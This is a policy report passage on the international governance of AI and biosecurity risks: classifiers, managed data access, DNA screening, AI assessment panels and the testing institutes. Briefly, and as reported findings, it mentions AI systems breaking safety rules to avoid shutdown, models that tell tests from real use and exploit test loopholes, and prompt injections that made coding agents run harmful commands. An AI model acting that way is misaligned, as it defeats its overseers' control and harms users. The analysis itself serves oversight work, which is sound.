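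Anthropic began running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. It also promised to share its procedure with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. The announcement named no other company that had adopted the procedure.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the project security theater. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

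Her objection is strongest for details that exist only in classified files. But a model might also help someone find and combine public information. *AI "Born Secret"?*, from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, describes how Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public sources. The government classified his work. The classifier may also reveal that someone is trying to build a weapon, even if Claude's answers don't help them.

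### What 96 percent accuracy means

In Anthropic's test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. The only errors were missed harmful prompts, so the same misses made up 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of the harmful ones, and 3.8 ÷ 5.2 is about 0.73. In real use, hardly any conversations are harmful.

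If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have roughly a 9 percent chance of making no errors on 80 of them. The perfect score therefore doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate that would be unworkable at scale.

Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

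| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than one flagged conversation in a hundred is harmful because harmful conversations, like missile attacks, are rare, so most alarms are false. Catching all 100 harmful conversations would barely change that proportion. To get as many true alarms as false ones, the developers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about one in 100,000, and they would need hundreds of thousands of harmless test conversations to confirm it.

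Adding a second check is easier. Suppose another program looks at each flagged conversation in context, clears 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 95 percent of the true ones. About 100 false alarms and 90 true ones remain, few enough for people to read. This works only if the second program does not make the same mistakes as the first.

Anthropic found that it needed such a check. During a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. Another tool, which summarizes flagged conversations in groups, labeled them as harmless. The classifier also caught harmful test prompts from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well on real traffic but gave no error rates.

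The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. A closer look takes a few minutes. If the company closed accounts or reported people to the authorities because of one flag, it would mostly punish students, journalists and engineers.

### What an international version would need

Both partners in the classifier are American, and anyone Claude refuses can try a model from another country. An international version would first need a list of indicators that foreigners are allowed to see. The NNSA cleared its list for one American company. The Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule could in principle make it illegal for a company to send abroad even test material it wrote itself. The NPT's ban on helping other countries build weapons would also limit what any nuclear power could share. A list for worldwide use would probably have to be vaguer than the American one, which would make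 the classifier less accurate.

Nuclear-armed governments could test a shared classifier without sharing their secrets. Each could write its own prompts in a secure building, run the classifier there and report only the error rates. This resembles the information barriers that Britain and Norway designed for warheads. But the other governments would have to trust the reported rates, and a government that found a gap in the classifier might prefer not to report it.

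Developers would also have to test the classifier in many languages, since its results might vary with the language as much as some models' advice on nuclear strikes does.

Open models are harder to safeguard. Anthropic can monitor Claude because the model runs under its control, but people who download an open model can run it without any classifier. Governments would also have to agree on whom to tell about an alarm, since a company in one country may detect a suspicious user in another, and that user's government may be the one that wants the weapon.

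### The dispute over bird flu research

Biologists had to decide how to handle dangerous results before anyone had built a system for sharing them selectively. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made H5N1-based bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

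Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never made such a request before. The editor of *Science* wanted the government to guarantee that responsible scientists could still get the missing details.

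Nobody had a way to provide them. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization in Geneva concluded that a system would be too difficult to set up quickly and favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board reconsidered revised versions in March and approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export license, which he did under protest. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

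The editors could only print everything or withhold the details from everyone, including laboratories in countries where H5N1 was circulating. The details might have helped those laboratories recognize a dangerous change in the virus. The months of argument delayed this benefit and made it easier for any would-be attacker to identify the two papers.

A managed-access system would have given the editors another choice. It would not have settled whether the teams should have done the experiments, which many critics considered the more important question.

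### Repairing DNA screening before describing the gap

Scientists can order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that software scans each order for sequences of concern, typically ones linked to toxins or pathogens.

In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past this software. They were preparing an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity that October. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that a US biosecurity official at the workshop, Greg McKelvey, advised them not to distribute their paper.

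The researchers followed a practice from computer security called *coordinated disclosure*, in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its makers privately and gives them time to repair it before publishing. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and policymakers. The partners tested the screening tools, developed updates and distributed them. *Science* published the study on 2 October 2025, after the updates were in wide use.

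Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, report that the updated tools detected an average of 97 percent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work like the originals. Before the updates, some of the tools could not detect such sequences reliably. The 97 percent figure depends on the accuracy of computer estimates of how likely each sequence was to work. Because it is an average, some tools may also have performed much worse than the figure suggests.

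The updates also do not settle how to handle proteins unlike anything in nature. An outside scientist told the Science Media Centre that predicting which newly designed proteins could be harmful would be a significant challenge.

Disclosure of security flaws is harder to coordinate in biology than in computing. A flaw in a web browser usually affects one company, which can repair it alone. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, 2026) explains that weaknesses in DNA screening tend to appear in several tools at once, because they arise from new biological knowledge or errors in public databases. Competitors must therefore be told about a flaw together, and any of them could leak it. A consortium founded in 2024 has drawn up data-sharing agreements for this purpose and is setting up a permanent working group.

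This method suits a danger that a few companies can fix. Fouchier and Kawaoka could not have waited for such a fix, because nobody can distribute a software update against a flu virus.

### How the access tiers work

After repairing the tools, the researchers still had to decide what to publish. Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted to withhold whatever might help an attacker.

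The researchers published the paper and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). NTI launched IBBIS in February 2024 as an independent organization with headquarters in Geneva. It controls access as follows:

- IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by potential hazard. The lowest contains summaries, the middle ones contain sensitive technical data, and the highest contains critical software.
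- Applicants state their identity, their affiliation and what they intend to do with the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.
- Approved users sign an agreement written for their case, which includes a promise not to pass the material on.
- IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organization will take over.

Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this permanently. The money matters because a dangerous file can outlast the project that produced it, and an archive that runs out of funds may become less secure or stop answering requests. According to Microsoft, *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for hazardous information.

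### Objections to managed access

Managed access lets a private committee decide who can do certain research. IBBIS can act faster than a group of governments, and no single government has a veto. But the committee answers to no electorate or parliament, and the endowment came from the company whose study it controls access to. An appeals process would help, as would figures on how many requests the committee refuses and from which countries.

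A scientist at a famous university is easier to check than one at a new institute in a poor country, even if both are equally honest. Committees that rely on affiliations and personal contacts may therefore exclude the people with the least access to other information. Unfair restrictions on data could also lead countries to withhold their own. Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to the World Health Organization's laboratories in 2007, partly because companies elsewhere could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford.

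Vetting also cannot prevent every leak. Suppose each approved user has a 1 percent chance of leaking the material, by carelessness or on purpose. With 10 independent users, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. With 50 users it is nearly 40 percent. The 1 percent figure is invented, but the risk rises with the number of users, so the highest tier should have few. A secrecy agreement may allow IBBIS to sue someone who breaks it, but a lawsuit cannot make the information secret again.

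A capable group could also rediscover the withheld material, especially since Microsoft says the researchers used open-source tools. Managed access therefore provides a delay, which is most useful if defenders repair their systems in that time, as the screening companies did before publication, and much less useful if no repair is possible.

The loss of replication is the objection I find hardest to answer, 

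because science normally relies on critics whom nobody has selected. If the committee approves only applicants it trusts, outsiders may wonder whether it has also kept out people who would have found mistakes. The IBBIS arrangement reduces this problem by letting approved scientists repeat and extend the work, which a simple cut to the paper would have prevented. The committee could reduce it further by approving some known skeptics.

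On balance, the case for managed access is strong for this study because the withheld material is specialized, most biologists can work without it, and the updates protect people who never see that material. The case is weaker for tools that thousands of scientists use every day.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes extending the approach to these tools. It ties access to a tool's level of risk and gives guidance on who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify them. An operator who controls access to a running tool, instead of handing out its files, can see how people use it and cut off anyone who abuses it. NTI has yet to define the risk tiers clearly or build a platform that demonstrates the idea, but it plans to do both.

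### Using a defense without seeing it

A DNA company can screen its orders without reading a list of dangerous sequences. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes SecureDNA, a project that the MIT Media Lab launched in 2019. Its software breaks each order into fragments and compares them with a database of hazardous sequences while both are encrypted. The customer's design stays private, and nobody can read the database as a guide to dangerous DNA.

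The software is free, as is a separate open-source screening tool from IBBIS. This partly answers the objection about poorer countries, because a company there can use the protection without persuading a committee. It does not help a local scientist who wants to study the hazard or check the quality of the database.

Free screening could also make regulation easier. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that governments have hesitated to require screening because it would put their own companies at a disadvantage, and that free, private software could remove this worry. It also says that the Biological Weapons Convention may already oblige its members to require such screening, since Article IV requires them to prevent the making of biological weapons on their territory. But it expects advances in protein design to make screening gradually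 less effective, so somebody will have to keep updating the database.

### The AIxBio forum

IBBIS guards particular files, while the AIxBio Global Forum tries to spread good practice in managing the biological risks of AI. NTI began planning the forum with a meeting of experts in January 2024, when no international body coordinated this work. The forum was meant to develop a shared understanding of the risks, establish ways to test AI models and add safeguards, and work toward global norms. Teran describes two early working groups, one on safeguards for biological design tools and the other on assessing risks, which brought together more than 50 experts.

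In August 2026 the forum had a new working group on how to test AI models for dangerous biological abilities. NTI runs it with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, and the American nonprofit SecureBio gives technical advice. Its participants come from organizations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that develop or carry out such tests. Membership is by invitation, and the list of members is not public.

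NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) sets stricter rules than IBBIS does. Participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and only at a general level. They must not share exact test prompts, ways around safeguards or laboratory instructions. The group will not test or certify models, audit companies or decide whether a model is safe to release.

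Such limits still leave much to discuss, because test results can mislead even if every number is correct. For example, a model may score higher at its maximum reasoning setting than at a lower one, and evaluators do not always report which they used. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the test failed to bring it out. Evaluators may also measure different things: what a model can do, whether its safeguards work, or whether people perform better with its help. None of these directly measures the risk of a biological attack, which also depends on who the attackers are and what else they need.

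The group plans a common form for reporting results and a shared set of terms. It also plans an exercise in which participants all use the same published or hypothetical finding to decide whether to release a model, so no one has to reveal a secret. If a Chinese and an American participant disagree, the organizers will try to work out whether the two read the evidence differently, assumed different attackers or accept different levels of risk.

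Because the group relies on public information, rivals can join more easily, but participants cannot examine results that companies keep private. Its reporting form will also be voluntary. NTI expects developers, governments and outside evaluators to use what the group publishes. The first evidence of success would be Chinese and Western organizations reporting their results in the same way.

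## International scientific panels on AI

Two international panels assess AI for governments. Like NTI's AIxBio working group, they have to rely on what others make public. A minister without scientific staff can cite the panels' reports instead of choosing among hundreds of papers, and other governments can't easily dismiss the reports as one country's opinion.

### The climate panel as a model

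The best-known assessment panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988. It turns research into findings in four steps:

1. Governments and scientific organizations nominate experts, and an elected bureau of scientists picks the authors. The 2021 volume on the physical science of climate had 234 of them.
2. The authors read the research, more than 14,000 publications for that volume, and attach a degree of certainty to each main finding. The terms have fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, and "very likely" at least 90 percent.
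3. Outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. The 2021 volume drew about 78,000 comments, and the authors had to respond to them all.
4. Government delegates go through a short summary line by line, and a sentence stays only if none of them objects. The authors can refuse any wording that contradicts the full chapters, which delegates accept as a whole without editing.

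Governments find it hard to disown a scientific finding they have approved. In 2021 every member government of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, including those of oil exporters, accepted the statement that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) adds that the work of assessment builds relationships among policymakers and makes them more willing to act.

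Approving a scientific summary doesn't bind governments to it. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report.

Approval can also remove information. In 2014 delegates cut charts from the summary that sorted emissions by countries' income, partly because some governments feared how others would use the groupings in treaty talks. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

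The whole process, which involves 195 governments, also takes five to seven years by Pouget and colleagues' estimate. That would be far too slow for AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double more than eight times in five years. If the trend held, models could handle tasks about 380 times as long when an assessment came out as when work on it began.

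### The International AI Safety Report

At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments commissioned the first international assessment of advanced AI. Britain led the assessment with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, and asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. He is one of the four scientists who convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and the other three now serve as senior advisers to the assessment.

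The *International AI Safety Report* appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and a first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's page for the report. Two shorter updates followed in October and November 2025 because a yearly report was already too slow to keep up with some developments. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026.

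More than 30 writers produced the International AI Safety Report and had full control over its text. An advisory panel, nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, commented on a draft. The writers made changes where they thought the comments justified them, and no government had to approve the text. The interim version included a short dissent from Ireland's representative, who found its tone "excessively negative". At the IPCC, an objection like that could have delayed the summary.

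The list of nominating countries in the 2026 edition includes China but not the United States. The 18 companies that reviewed the draft included American ones such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese ones. Britain's AI Security Institute still provides the secretariat, together with Bengio's research institute in Quebec.

The first full edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects in 2026 to focus on risks from the most capable general-purpose models, partly to avoid repeating the work of the new UN panel.

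### What the 2026 edition found about misuse

The evidence on misuse varies widely in quality. Criminals are known to use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images, but nobody has systematic data on how often. Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence that criminals and government-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. Much of that evidence comes from security analyses by AI companies, each of which sees only the attackers who use its own models.

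The evidence on biological weapons is more indirect. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice build such a weapon. This is a reason for caution, but the tests may have been too weak to rule it out. Testing has also become less reliable, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

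Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for firm data, the harm may come first. A panel can describe several possible futures instead of only the best-supported one, though this doesn't remove the dilemma. The 2026 edition does so with scenarios and forecasts that draw on research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute.

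### How the UN chose its panel

Governments agreed in September 2024 that the UN should have an AI panel. The UN General Assembly created it without a vote on 26 August 2025, through a resolution called *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not bar people who work for AI companies.

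Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the UN's artificial intelligence panel, and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a list of 40. Their appointment by the General Assembly would normally have been a formality, but the United States demanded a recorded vote in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

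The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. According to the Inquirer, she also said that Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and she complained that the selection was not transparent. Ukraine's delegate objected that the Russian member helped manage a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest.

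Other governments supported the panel but wanted different things from it. China asked it to treat helping less advanced countries as a core issue. Britain urged the members to agree on rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them.

Despite the American vote against it, the panel has two American and two Chinese members, the most the rules allow per country. But the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, so its opposition matters far more than its single vote out of 121.

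### A report in four months

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, said at the launch that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half and that its figures ran only through May, according to a United Nations transcript.

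The members worked by broad consensus, and none had to endorse every point. Ressa described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation to be included. The findings are therefore safer to cite, but a government planning for the worst case would need other sources.

The panel postponed wider consultation with outside experts until after publication. Drafts of IPCC reports and the International AI Safety Report went through outside review before publication.

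### What the panel found on security

The most detailed security findings concern cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model called Mythos because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The panel lists some of the results:

- The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine from a distance.
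- It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in code that automated tools had tested five million times.
- The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.
- In a test that asks an AI agent to reproduce known flaws in real software, the newest models succeeded on 83.1 percent of 1,507 tasks. The best figure a year earlier was 22.6 percent.

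The panel stresses that defenders benefit from the same ability, but does not predict which side will gain more. AI agents are also targets. Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code tricked widely used coding agents into running harmful commands in up to 84 percent of attempts.

The account of Mythos shows both the value and the weakness of this kind of assessment. It gives a government official the main facts in two pages. But for the discoveries, the panel cites an Anthropic announcement and a post by the makers of Firefox, so on this point the independent panel was largely relaying what companies had chosen to publish. The panel also miscalculates the increase in Firefox repairs, calling it a surge of 1,000 percent when its own figures imply between 1,300 and 2,000 percent. The error is harmless, but outside reviewers might have caught it.

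The panel writes that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed for a biological or chemical attack, but that the real extent of the danger remains poorly understood. That uncertainty fits the trial in which novices with AI did no better overall in the laboratory. The claim about expertise goes somewhat further than the trial supports, although it may hold for people with more training.

The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and it cites laboratory tests in which systems broke their safety rules to avoid being shut down. The companies that build advanced models also design most of the safety tests, set their own limits for release and decide which results outsiders see. The panel compares this arrangement unfavorably with those for medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess.

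### Military uses

The UN panel is not allowed to study military AI. A June 2025 draft of its founding resolution said only that the resolution itself focused on the non-military domain. The final version also limits "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to that domain. A separate UN General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers only military AI.

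The line between civilian and military uses is difficult to apply to technology that has both. The panel concluded that its mandate excludes chemical and biological misuse in the military domain. It can therefore assess whether AI helps a terrorist make a pathogen, but probably not whether AI helps an army do so. A tool that finds flaws in software is equally useful to criminals, defenders and military hackers, but the panel can discuss only its use by the first two.

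Excluding military uses probably made agreement on the panel easier, since governments guard their military programs closely, but it also leaves a large gap. The International AI Safety Report has no chapter on military uses either, so neither the panel nor the report assesses whether governments are giving machines too much authority in nuclear warning systems.

### The Geneva Dialogue

The resolution that created the panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss policy. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. The United Nations (2026) scheduled the panel's presentation for the opening day. The rest of the program covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. Organizers had collected more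 than 1,500 written submissions.

Many delegations were less concerned about misuse than about being left behind. In *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, told Kawamori that developing countries feared they might never catch up with the two countries that have nearly all the leading developers. Bengio had heard similar questions from governments when he and Ressa met them in New York in June.

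The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. Its co-chairs write a summary, and the co-chairs of the second meeting, in New York in May 2027, will try to get governments to agree on priorities. The panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). The panel may issue shorter briefs before then. The example topics it has named include children's safety, the environment and financial markets, but not cyberattacks or biological weapons. During a review in the session that begins in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues.

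### How the two AI panels compare

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final say over the text | Governments, for the summary | Chair and writers | The 40 members |
| Role of governments | 195 approve the summary | More than 30 countries and organizations advise | The General Assembly appoints the members |
| Pace | Five to seven years | About yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly |
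| Subject | Climate change | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of all non-military AI |
| Main evidence | Peer-reviewed research | Published research, not all peer-reviewed | Published research and company documents |

Both AI panels write their reports independently of governments but rely on governments to operate. One government has hosted the International AI Safety Report since it began. The UN panel's members promise not to take instructions from any government, but the resolution that created the panel provided no new budget, and its work depended on donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

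The two reports differ most in depth. The UN panel's section on security is three pages long and also covers the environment, although the report discusses AI agents and testing in other sections too. Bengio and colleagues devote about 14 pages to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical risks alone. The UN panel has much more on languages, jobs, schools and health care, which matter to governments without AI developers of their own.

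Neither panel has a way to receive secret information. For example, the American government used secret weapons knowledge to test Claude for nuclear risks, and that knowledge cannot be included in either panel's report. Company reviewers may correct mistakes in a draft, but they are not required to disclose the results of their companies' unpublished tests.

### Whether the world needs two

The UN panel is open to the complaint that it duplicates the International AI Safety Report. Bengio leads both efforts, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. The panel also cites the report for some of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. Agreement between the two is therefore not independent confirmation.

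Pouget and colleagues had argued for two reports in August 2024, before the UN panel existed, after a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford University institute. They thought that no single body could meet all the demands on it, for three reasons:

- Governments accept findings more readily if they help write them, but their involvement slows the work and may dilute it.
- A report on advanced AI alone would frustrate countries that worry more about missing its benefits. A report on everything would lose focus.
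- Peer-reviewed research is the most reliable, but it leaves out the newest results, many of which belong to companies.

They therefore wanted the UN to run a broad process like the IPCC's, in which governments would help write reports over several years. Independent scientists would publish a separate yearly report on advanced AI, hosted permanently by a body such as the OECD. The two groups would share advisers and hold joint events, but each could publish without waiting for the other.

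The UN followed only part of this advice. Its panel is broad, but scientists write the reports every year and governments do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues had warned that this combination could dilute the coverage of risk without winning the political support that government approval brings. The three pages on security suggest that they were right about the coverage of risk. As for political support, the 117 votes gave the panel's members some standing, but no government has committed itself to any of its findings.

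The main reason to keep both reports now is that they cover different subjects. This argument is weaker than the original one, but still reasonable while the UN panel is new and may not continue after its first review. Pouget and colleagues themselves thought that if only one report were possible, it should probably be the UN's.

### Politics and secrecy

Bengio defends the lack of government approval as protection against politics. At the launch, he pointed to the wrangling over IPCC summaries and argued that mixing evidence with preferences distorts the truth. He sees the panel as the source of evidence and the Dialogue as the place for governments to say what they want. A reporter objected that climate scientists had spent decades describing a problem without getting governments to solve it. Bengio answered that panel members can still campaign as individuals.

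The separation is less clean than he suggests. The report calls a UN-based forum for AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", which comes close to a recommendation and favors the panel's parent organization. In the press release, Ressa said that the risks to "our species" are too high, a stronger statement than the members agreed on. Neither example shows that politics distorted the findings, but governments that already distrust the panel can cite both against it.

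Line-by-line approval might not have helped. The United States opposed the panel's existence, so requiring every government's consent might have prevented any report from being published.

The reliance on public evidence is harder to defend, and the panel says little in its defence. Ressa said that only developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, and that everyone else sees what developers choose to share. She wanted independent evaluators to have access that protects users' privacy. Pouget and colleagues proposed that trusted intermediaries collect confidential data from companies, remove or combine the sensitive parts, and pass the result to scientists. They thought national AI safety institutes were well placed to do this because the institutes already have technical staff and working relations with the companies. Companies might share less with an institute that also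 regulates them.

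## Governments exchanging AI test results and incident reports

The two international panels have to work from published evidence, but some governments can produce their own. Britain, Japan, Singapore and several others have set up institutes that test AI models, and these institutes have been comparing their methods since 2024. The United States and China share much less with each other. They agreed only in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

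### The network of AI institutes

The institutes formed their network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists members in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

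According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the members changed the network's mandate and name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that Britain coordinates it. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes more technical work, which governments that disagree about regulation may find easier to support.

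The members have tested models together three times, starting with a pilot in November 2024. In the second round, they studied how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led that round, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. In the third, the members tested *agents*, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the same department, lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the subjects.

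Members divided up the work, and the EU's AI Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The network published the results at its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. The main aim was to improve the tests rather than grade the models. In this respect the rounds resemble the 1955 Geneva conference, where physicists from several countries compared their measurements of the same nuclei.

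AISI names nine participants in the third round, and the same nine took part in the second. The United States, home to most of the leading developers outside China, is the missing member. It has cooperated more closely with Britain in bilateral work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the American and British institutes' joint test of OpenAI's model o1 in 2024, before its release.

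### Why two testers get different scores

Two honest testers can give the same model very different scores. For example, a model might solve a hacking exercise in 30 percent of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will report about 30 percent. One who allows five independent attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. The 30 percent figure is more useful for predicting how the model will behave in ordinary use, while the 83 percent figure is a better measure of what a patient attacker could do with it.

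Testers also differ in *elicitation*, the effort they put into getting a model's best performance through clearer instructions, better tools or more computing time. They score answers differently too, so one tester may accept a partly correct answer that another rejects.

Two governments unaware of these differences could quarrel over a model, as the seismologists did in 1959, when each delegation drew its own formula from the same data. The network's first guidance on best practice, which members completed around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, is meant to prevent this. It is written for outside evaluators, who test models they did not build, and recommends that they state what they want to find out, choose tests that fit that purpose, record the model's settings and the scoring rules, keep logs, and improve their elicitation step by step.

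### What the network publishes and withholds

The network publishes its methods but not every detail behind them. In a paper for the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute favors as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and method, combined with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators would withhold test questions about cyberattacks or about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would also withhold the techniques they used to get past a model's safeguards.

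Keeping test questions secret limits misuse and also helps prevent *contamination*, which happens when the questions end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce memorized answers, which raises its score without improving its ability. Contamination can ruin a harmless arithmetic test as easily as a test about weapons, so evaluators may have to keep some questions secret even when nobody could misuse them.

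Papers by two other members, which AISI summarizes, show that the field is unsettled. Singapore's institute asked how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and surroundings, rather than the model alone. France's institute asked what to test first when time, expertise and computing power are short. It advised evaluators to start with the decision their results will inform and ask which results would change it.

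Because the guidance is public, Chinese evaluators can use it without joining the network or negotiating with anyone. But they cannot see the withheld questions or help decide what counts as good practice.

### The first official US–China talks

In November 2023 the American and Chinese governments recognized a need for official talks on AI, and held the first in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest. Sandia's staff had experience with such contacts from the exchanges with China's nuclear laboratories in the 1990s.

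Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says that the United States sent technical experts to the talks, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier talks on climate had done.

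When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by the time it was written. The Geneva channel ended after the American government changed in 2025, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a Tsinghua University researcher found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

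### A dialogue led by trade officials

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Expectations for the talks were low. Analyst Paul Triolo, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought a first meeting might settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

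Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session in the United States in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the session was part of the regular consultations on trade and the economy.

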